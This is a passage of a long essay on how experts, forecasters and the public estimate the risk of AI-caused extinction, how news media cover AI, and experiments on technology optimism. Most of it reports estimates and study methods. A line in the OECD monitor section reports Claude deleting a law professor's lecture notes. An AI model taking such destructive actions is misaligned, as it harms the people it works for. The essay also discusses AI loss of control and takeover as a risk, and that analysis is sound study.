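Self-selected audiences can give very different answers from other survey respondents. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers had changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the difference.

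*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The AI Impacts survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because it drew its list of researchers from venues where those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) did include company staff, and 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewers had picked people who work on that subject, who may take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

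According to AI Impacts, the University College London survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, and its team excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is criticising a rival, but a lower response rate leaves more room for bias.

Two smaller polls followed the Hugging Face break-in. In one, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. That share is no higher than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, although the questions differ and a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The largest group, 37.9 per cent, thought malicious use by people was the main danger of the next ten years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*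 (2026) adds that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called it low, and some said too little is known to give a number. If a survey requires a percentage, people in this last group must either guess or be left out.

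### Forecasters and specialists

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that being skilled at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has therefore compared specialists with superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting things like elections and wars.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent months forecasting possible catastrophes and arguing about them. It recruited the participants, so there is no response rate to compare with those of AI Impacts. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The arguments did little to bring the two groups closer. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Both figures are lower than those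 from AI Impacts partly because they exclude disempowerment.

Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, and the specialists may have entered their field because they were already worried. Both are reasons to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure. But they earned their record on events that happen often enough for past frequencies to help, and their forecasts of AI progress in the same tournament were poor. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These errors don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, but anyone who expects slow progress will also expect less danger this century.

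The institute now questions a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and measures their accuracy over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert expects AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about a disaster caused by AI that would kill at least a tenth of the world's people, or more than 800 million. Most of humanity would survive a disaster of that size. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article on this research says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but calls the odds worryingly high.

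### Warnings from insiders

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Hubinger considers the risk from present chatbots low. His concern is a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system.

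That same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. He was endorsing a figure already in the news, so his answer is not an independent estimate. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who gave the Hinton Lectures that November, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

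Other insiders have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on the subject, gave his in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Alex Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem, put the risk at about one in three. He says the figure is intuitive and does not come from a formal model, so it is no more based on his theorem than other people's estimates are.

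| Person | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | none stated | over 10% |
| Turner | extinction or civilisation derailed | none stated | none stated | about 33% |
| Irving | extinction | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Tegmark | loss of control | next few decades | an unrestrained race | far above 50% |
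| Williams | extinction | three years | no regulation or joint slowdown | 70% |

AI company staff who speak up are worth listening to because they have seen systems and internal discussions that outsiders have not. Their knowledge is more useful for questions such as how fast models are improving and whether the safety teams have a plan than for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, since no company has one to examine. They are also not a random sample of staff. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, the worry at Anthropic isn't confined to a few dissidents, although people already worried about AI may also have been the most likely to join the company and stay.

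In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes both the post and the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with most of it but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down. An executive who says that his industry's products will soon surpass people in every field is also advertising them. He gains less by admitting that they might escape control, so Wang's warning about control is better evidence of what he believes.

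Joint statements often have many signatories but give little detail. A one-sentence statement in 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 per cent. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which Hinton also signed, and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. The demands have become more specific since 2023, but a list of signatures doesn't show how many people read the text and declined to sign.

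Equally distinguished people disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an unstoppable takeover overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will filter the information everyone receives. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general abilities of humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models do not reason reliably, though he also wants strict regulation. Mitchell and Marcus mainly doubt that superintelligence is close, which does not settle whether it would be safe. LeCun disputes the danger more directly, but his view also rests on his judgement.

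### What a probability means without past cases

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check weather forecasts. Over hundreds of forecasts that give a 10 per cent chance of rain, rain should follow about one time in ten. An extinction estimate expresses a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the speaker would think a bet fair if the bet could be paid out. Hinton has called such numbers "a wild guess".

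Waiting would do little to settle disagreements about the risk of extinction. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The first then gives survival a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent, so if humanity survived the decade, that would favour the second estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

Some of the estimates can be compared by converting them to yearly risks. Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, which would add up to about 54 per cent by 2100 if the yearly risk stayed the same. His estimate is therefore much more pessimistic than the median answer to AI Impacts, which was also 10 per cent but had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction. The two would be similar only if nearly all the danger fell within the next ten years. Williams's 70 per cent in three years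 is about 33 per cent a year, but it assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, which he may consider unlikely.

An estimate can also spread without new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models' answers clustered around 10 per cent, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' survey had given answers from 0 to 100. The models presumably picked up the figure from people's writing. People read one another too, so a hundred experts who say 10 per cent do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

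About half of the AI researchers who replied to the surveys saw at least a one in ten chance of an outcome comparable to extinction, so the worry is not confined to outsiders and cranks. The surveys give almost no help in deciding whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, which requires going back to the arguments about goals, training and control.

### What the public says when asked

The public is much less hopeful about AI than the people who work on it. Portfolio reports that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts but only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts, so the public seems to expect AI to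 be less capable but more harmful than experts do.

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent called it somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

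The 53 per cent is a share of people, whereas the experts' 10 per cent is a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public thinks extinction five times as likely as experts do. Somebody who thinks the chance is 15 per cent might well choose "somewhat likely" from a short list of phrases, because 15 per cent is a high chance for something as serious as human extinction.

In September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. National-security professionals were more pessimistic that month. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority judged that the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for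 the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral, supported that survey.

### Differences between countries

Worry is also common outside the United States. In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026, 18 per cent said that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, and another 41 per cent said they were more justified than exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) describes this as more than 60 per cent, but the two figures total 59. Among people over 60, 68 per cent called the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30.

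*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It reports that 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Both countries are rich and use a great deal of technology, so neither wealth nor familiarity with technology explains the gap by itself.

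Researchers know less about public attitudes outside the United States. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which 28.3 per cent covered the United States and only 10.4 per cent compared several countries. They were surprised that hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Much of this literature concerns trust in particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or policing, and people who accept AI in a hospital may still fear a superintelligence.

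### Worry that seldom comes up

To find out whether people dwell on a threat, pollsters need to ask more than whether it frightens them. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, after news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

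Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, use these results to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their figures reflect opinion in 2025 better than in the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate made headlines in several countries. Still, the results resemble those from AI researchers, many of whom said disaster had a sizeable chance when asked but seldom named it as their main worry.

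These polls are evidence against the claim that popular discussion neglects technology's harms. Only 17 per cent of Americans expect AI to do their country good, and more than half call the destruction of humanity likely. Both results would be odd if people heard almost nothing but good news about AI. The second also fits poorly with Joy's narrower complaint about catastrophe.

The news may contain more about harm than the claim implies. Coverage may instead be mostly cheerful, but people discount it because they have watched films about murderous machines, fear for their jobs or distrust technology companies. Or the worry may be shallow, an answer that people make up when a pollster raises the subject and then forget. That would fit its low place among their concerns. Polls alone cannot separate these explanations, because they record what people believe but not where they learned it.

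## Content analyses of how the media cover AI and technology

Content analyses can show whether news about AI is mostly positive, but the result can depend on which articles researchers include, what they count as a benefit or a danger, and whether people or software classify the articles.

### How the rules affect the count

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast of Stanford University and Horvitz of Microsoft searched everything *The New York Times* published from 1986 to 2016, more than three million articles. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. They chose paragraphs because a single sentence often lacks context, while people who read a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage.

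Three paid workers read each paragraph. They rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and ticked which hopes and concerns on a fixed list it expressed. One concern on the list was "loss of control", with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

The workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three must tick a concern before it counted. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading the ticked paragraphs themselves. In the table, precision is the share of counted paragraphs that express the concern, and recall is the share of paragraphs expressing it that were counted.

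| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Recall for a single vote is 1.00 by construction, because the study checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. With a one-vote rule, it found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. If the workers made errors at the same rate for this concern as for military uses, about 187 of the 231 were genuine, and a two-vote rule would have found about 110. The choice of rule could therefore halve the total for the same coverage. Trends are more reliable than totals, because the same rule applies to every year.

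Two coders can also agree on most articles by chance. If each marks 10 per cent of articles at random as mentioning extinction, they will agree on 82 per cent of the articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance and subtracts the result from 1. The random coders score 1 − 0.18/0.18 = 0, and coders who always agree score 1. Fast and Horvitz reported only that 70 per cent of workers agreed on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, when tossing a coin would have produced 50 per cent.

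Language models now do much of this work. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) had two people sort 1,060 descriptions of harm from news articles, and the two agreed closely (an alpha of 0.97). OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the same descriptions but matched the human coders much less well, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The team therefore analysed only the six of its twelve broad categories in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases.

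In a second study by the same three researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o scored 0.90 with only seven categories to choose from. A model's accuracy on one coding task is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A larger sample doesn't correct a model's errors, because a model that misreads a certain kind of article will probably misread all articles of that kind in the same way.

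### Coverage before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz found that optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The proportion of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its very low level in the 1980s, but the 231 mentions amount to less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs collected. Hopes for AI in medicine grew, while articles about AI and work became less hopeful and more fearful. Fast and Horvitz also trained software on their coded paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of loss of control followed a similar trend.

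The ratio of two or three to one is only a rough guide to how often the newspaper mentioned benefits and harms. Excitement about a technical breakthrough counted as optimism, even if the article named no benefit. One of the listed concerns was that AI was advancing too slowly, a complaint that peaked in 1988, so some of the pessimistic articles may have been about disappointing progress rather than danger.

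Reporting on technology in general was also favourable in the 1980s and became less so. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, coded 250 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* between 1986 and 2013. It rated 15 articles from 1986 as clearly positive, 60 per cent of that year's sample, compared with 4 from 2013, or 16 per cent (ITIF, 2017). Those percentages imply samples of only 25 articles a year, but a fall from 15 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance. The later articles that weren't clearly positive may have been balanced rather than hostile.

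ITIF takes the industry's side in this debate. Its press release warned that pessimistic and sometimes "technophobic" criticism would encourage unwise regulation, so it had an interest in finding that the press had become too gloomy. ITIF also found that claims about benefits tended to come from companies, and claims about problems from government and civil society.

Pew Research Center's *When Technology Makes Headlines* examined 437 American news stories about technology from June 2009 to June 2010. The most common theme, that technology makes life more productive, appeared in 23 per cent of stories, only slightly ahead of the next, that the internet is not secure, at 18 per cent. A theme counted only if it took up at least a quarter of the story, so a warning confined to one paragraph would usually have gone unrecorded, whereas Fast and Horvitz's method would have picked it up.

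The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined British coverage of AI in 2018. Nielsen, then its director, gives the main results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33 per cent of the sources journalists cited, almost twice the share from universities. These figures measure who set the subject, not how favourable the coverage was, since an article about a new product can be critical. But the researchers also judged that the coverage encouraged readers to expect that AI could solve nearly any problem. A Canadian team likewise found very few critical voices in established news media.

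Other reviews had similar findings. Nielsen cites one by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, who looked at 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. Garvey and Maskal (2020) used software to rate the tone of news about AI and rejected the complaint that the media were biased against it. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, object that it is often hard to see why such software gave an article its rating.

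The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that *The New York Times* is the main source of data in several of the most comprehensive ones, so those studies partly measure the same articles. Most of the research also covers Britain and the United States, and concentrates on respected newspapers that many people never read. Still, the results from Britain and Canada make it unlikely that the favourable tone was limited to one American newspaper.

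### How the tone changed after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To see how news coverage changed, Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from the six months before the release and the six months after. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*. Together, the sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before the release and 842 a month after.

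Software labelled the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning, a crime or someone being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Part of this increase may be because the average article mentioned AI a third more often after the release, which gave it more chances to mention danger. But danger-related labels also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of all labels, which more mentions of AI would not explain.

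A sentence with a danger-related label might describe AI detecting fraud, so two people read 400 of the labelled sentences to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the release and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Many of the later sentences concerned specific abuses such as fraud and deepfakes. The share of labelled sentences that referred vaguely to the dangers of AI roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent.

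Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that coverage had become much more alarmist. The figures show growing concern with danger, but "alarmist" suggests that the concern was excessive. Some of the change may be accurate reporting, because ChatGPT gave cheats and fraudsters a new tool.

Ittefaq and co-authors (2025) compared news about AI in 12 countries and found it relatively more negative in North America. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) examined whether this negativity was specific to AI or common to news in general. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024, from 12 English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles in which AI was not a central topic. Two language models rated each article as positive, neutral or negative.

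| Region | Negative share of AI articles | Negative share of comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

AI articles in North American newspapers were 2.3 to 2.6 times as likely to be negative as those in the other regions. They were still about a fifth less likely to be negative than other articles in the same newspapers (33.1% versus 40.8%).

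Piper and Pearman's published coefficients imply that about 25 per cent of the North American AI articles were positive and 42 per cent neutral, compared with about 29 and 31 per cent of the comparison articles. The AI articles were therefore less negative only because more of them were neutral. In each of the other regions, more than half of the AI articles were positive.

Piper and Pearman also used the models to identify the moral of each story. Stories from North America were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as one about risk, privacy or accountability. The gap shrank to 5.0 points once they allowed for the articles' tone, so about two-thirds of it goes along with North America's generally more negative reporting. The negative stories clustered around politics, law, media and entertainment, while stories about AI in healthcare, finance and computer chips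 were more favourable.

The comparison with other news is the weaker part of the study. The comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so they mention AI in passing or contain the letters by accident, as in "Air India". The models were still asked how these articles represented AI, which has no sensible answer for a report on a delayed flight, so they may have rated the mood of the whole story instead. The 40.8 per cent is therefore a doubtful measure of how negative ordinary news is.

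The comparison between regions avoids this problem because it covers only AI articles, but it has other limits. Only four newspapers represent North America, and *The Wall Street Journal* supplied 39 per cent of their AI articles. One of the two Chinese sources, *China Daily*, belongs to the Communist Party, so its positive coverage may reflect official policy. All the sources publish in English, while most people in China, India and the Middle East read in other languages.

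### Which harms the news reports

An article can be negative about AI without mentioning that it might kill people. Allaham and colleagues' global study is more informative about which harms articles mention. They searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and downloaded 42,853 from 27 countries. Missing pages and paywalls kept them from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 of the downloaded articles. An article could belong to more than one of the six categories they analysed.

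| Kind of risk | Share of articles that report a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of the six, appearing in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of everything the team downloaded. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, and lowest in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it in 9.1 per cent of their articles, somewhat more often than left-wing outlets, at 6.8 per cent.

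Allaham and colleagues' second study shows how much such a ranking depends on the list of categories. It covered six countries, including the United States, Britain and India, and used a standard list compiled at MIT, which has no separate heading for existential risk. Stories about extinction fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with stories about chatbots that give unreliable answers. This heading applied to 20.0 per cent of the American articles. Under it, right-wing outlets wrote mostly about catastrophe and left-wing outlets mostly about weak safeguards and unreliability, so two newspapers with the same score could leave readers worried about different things.

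Some critics believe the news covers extinction too much. Nielsen describes the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about an "AI panic". She argues that journalists distract readers from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage by emphasizing possible extinction. Her argument does not match the average article in the global figures, since job losses, political deception, privacy and discrimination all came up more often than extinction, although environmental damage came up about a quarter as often as extinction. Counts like these also give a front-page headline the same weight as one sentence near the end of a business story, so extinction could be rare in the news as a whole and still prominent where it appears.

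### Counts for 2025 and 2026

All of these article counts stop before the end of 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations and warnings of September 2026. The best later evidence comes from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor follows news events involving AI and uses language models to pick out those in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards").

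The number of such events has grown quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a paper from April, gives a total of 14,530, and by 10 November the monitor listed about 18,935. But at a conference in January, OECD (2026) staff reported that incidents had remained stable relative to all AI-related events, and by November the monitor's website stated that they had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". Both statements suggest that the rise in the number of harmful events reflects the growing volume of AI news.

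The mix of harms has changed too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper published in February 2026, sorts the reports into 14 themes. Some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some took a shrinking share, and others drew attention only occasionally.

The monitor's definition of harm is broad. In November 2026 its incidents included 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. Its hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres. A falling share is therefore unlikely to mean that the monitor counts only the worst cases.

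The more serious problem is that the monitor counts each event once, however many articles cover it. An attack that fills newspapers for weeks counts as much as the lecture notes. Harmful events could become a smaller share of all AI events while taking up more of what people read, and this may well have happened in the summer and autumn of 2026. The OECD's figures are good evidence that harmful events have not displaced other AI news, but weak evidence of how much coverage harmful events receive.

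### Social media and fiction

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 people who work in the field. They identified three main debates, including one about how people should use AI, and in particular whether to slow or speed up its development. They aimed to map the debates rather than count supporters, so the study shows that the argument about slowing down had become prominent, but not which side had more support.

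Hostile machines are common in films and novels. HAL kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Skynet starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* series, and machines farm human beings in *The Matrix*. Friendly robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E are popular too, and a few famous examples can't show which portrayal is more common. But fiction openly portrays machines turning on people, the catastrophic kind of harm that news articles seldom mention. Nielsen notes that some news articles about AI carry a picture of a Terminator. Fast and Horvitz gave their coders Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples of lost control, so their total for that category could include film reviews. People who know of the danger only from such films may take it less seriously because the films also contain fantastical elements such as time travel.

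### Whether the coverage neglects harms

In the simplest sense, the media neglect harms if they mention them less often than benefits. Most studies of coverage before ChatGPT support the claim that they do, as do Piper and Pearman's results for China, India and the Middle East. In their North American results, however, negative articles about AI outnumbered positive ones by about four to three. These studies mostly rated tone, and an article with a positive tone can still mention a harm.

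Allaham and colleagues' global figures allow a more direct comparison of harms and benefits. GPT-4o found some effect of AI, good or bad, in 32,439 articles, and a harm in 16,312 of them. The other 16,127 presumably reported only benefits. If just 186 of the articles that reported a harm, about 1 per cent, also mentioned a benefit, then benefits came up more often than harms. This is very likely, because journalists often mention both. In the six-country study, 12,385 articles reported a harm and 8,550 reported only other effects, so benefits came up more often only if at least 31 per cent of the articles about harms also mentioned a benefit. Harms may well come up less often than benefits, but since 2022 they have appeared in more than half of the articles in each study that reported an effect of AI.

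There is better support for the claim that the media cover everyday harms but not catastrophic ones. Jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination dominate the reports of harm, and about one in 36 of the downloaded articles mentioned an existential risk. But Joy's complaint that hardly anyone had publicised the danger no longer holds, because someone who reads a few articles about AI every week would see such a risk mentioned several times a year. The subject may come up more often now, since the count ended in October 2024.

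A count alone can't show whether harms receive less attention than the evidence warrants, and estimates of the risk of extinction vary too widely to settle whether one article in 36 is too few. Coverage of everyday harms could be compared with a record of what has gone wrong, but the OECD's monitor can't serve as that record because it is compiled from the news and omits any harm that no journalist reports. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that the monitor's events are probably only a subset of the total, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

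## Psychological experiments on judging technology's benefits and risks

Readers might weigh the benefits and harms of technology unequally even if newspapers covered both equally. Psychologists study this by changing one detail in a description of a technology and comparing the judgements of people who read different versions. Because they assign the versions at random, a difference between the groups is evidence of cause and effect, which polls and counts of articles cannot provide. But the tasks are artificial, and many participants have been students.

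### The technology effect

Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016), in *The Technology Effect*, proposed that people expect a venture to succeed merely because it involves technology. They thought this was because people notice and remember successful inventions, which change daily life, but forget failed ones, which change nothing and which nobody likes to talk about. Over the years, they suggested, people come to associate technology with success automatically.

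In their first experiment, 63 undergraduates each made six decisions about how to divide an imaginary $100,000 between a savings certificate that paid a guaranteed 5 per cent and a stock with an expected return of 6.5 per cent. The six stocks had the same possible returns with the same probabilities. Three came from industries such as nanotechnology and medical devices, and three from industries such as insurance and restaurants. Half of the students saw graphs in which past share prices had risen steeply, and the other half saw nearly flat ones.

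| Past share prices | Share of money put into technology stocks | Share put into other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rising steeply | 46.1% | 38.4% |
| Nearly flat | 40.5% | 38.9% |

A rising graph led students to invest more in nanotechnology but not in restaurants. When the graphs were flat, the type of industry made little difference. Clark and colleagues also asked 84 other students to divide a sum among ten industries, five of them technological. These students gave 60 per cent of the money to the technological industries, compared with 50 per cent under an even split.

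The students showed a bias by treating identical prospects differently, but it is harder to say that they were too optimistic. Anyone who cared only about the average return would have put everything into stocks, which averaged 6.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the alternative. Across both kinds of graph, students put 4.6 percentage points more into technology stocks than into the others, which raised their expected return by about $69 a year per decision.

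The second experiment gives clearer evidence of excess. Clark and colleagues asked 143 students to imagine working for a mining company and to choose how much thorium, a metal, to take from a supply they shared with four other people. If the five requests exceeded the supply, everybody got nothing. Otherwise each person received sweets in proportion to their request. The students knew that a certain amount was guaranteed, with either a 20 or a 50 per cent chance of more. Some read that any increase would come from solar technology, some that it would come from swarm robotics, which few students knew much about, and some that it would be down to luck.

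When the chance of an increase was 50 per cent, students asked for an average of 25.7 units if the increase depended on robots, 17.5 if it depended on solar technology and 17.4 if it depended on luck. Five people who each asked for 25.7 units would have asked for 128.5 in total, more than the maximum possible harvest of 125, so none of them would have received any sweets.

When the chance was only 20 per cent, however, students in the robot group took 14.6 units, the least of any group. Averaged over both chances, requests were 3.5 units higher with robots than with solar technology. Clark and colleagues reported this difference as significant, but it is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction. By the usual two-sided test, random variation alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The experiment is therefore evidence of excessive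 hope for an unfamiliar technology with good odds, but hardly any evidence of a general bias towards technology.

Clark and colleagues then used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. In one round, "technology" shares a key with "success", and "non-technology" shares the other with "failure". In another round, the pairings are swapped. Of 60 students who sorted names of industries, 58 were faster when "technology" was paired with "success", as were 49 of 53 who sorted names of products. The result is strong and consistent, but the non-technological products included soap, bricks and hammers. Some of the difference may arise because few people associate objects like bricks with success.

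None of these studies tested whether the association comes from remembering successes and forgetting failures. All the participants were undergraduates, and Clark and colleagues acknowledged that people may behave differently when they make real decisions. Independent teams would need to replicate the effect in larger and more varied groups before anyone could use it to explain how a whole society thinks.

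People's optimism about a tool also changes easily depending on what they compare it with. Li, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of tool comparisons when estimating the likelihood of task success*, gave 71 students tasks such as knocking over a stake with a ball. The students put their chance of success at 63 per cent when somebody else had a worse tool and at 50 per cent when somebody else had a better one, though their own tool was the same. The study doesn't replicate the work of Clark and colleagues, because most people wouldn't call balls and spoons technology, but it suggests that hearing about a better machine can make people less confident in the one they have.

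A more basic difficulty is that expecting a technology to work is different from expecting it to be harmless. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, works extremely well and is still dangerous. Somebody with a strong technology effect might expect superintelligence to arrive sooner and be more powerful, and so have more reason to fear it. The effect would lead people to neglect a danger mainly if they assumed that a later invention would remove it. Clark and colleagues give the example of somebody who eats badly because they are sure doctors will one day have a device for cleaning arteries. People could similarly assume that engineers will have solved alignment by the time it matters.

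### The affect heuristic

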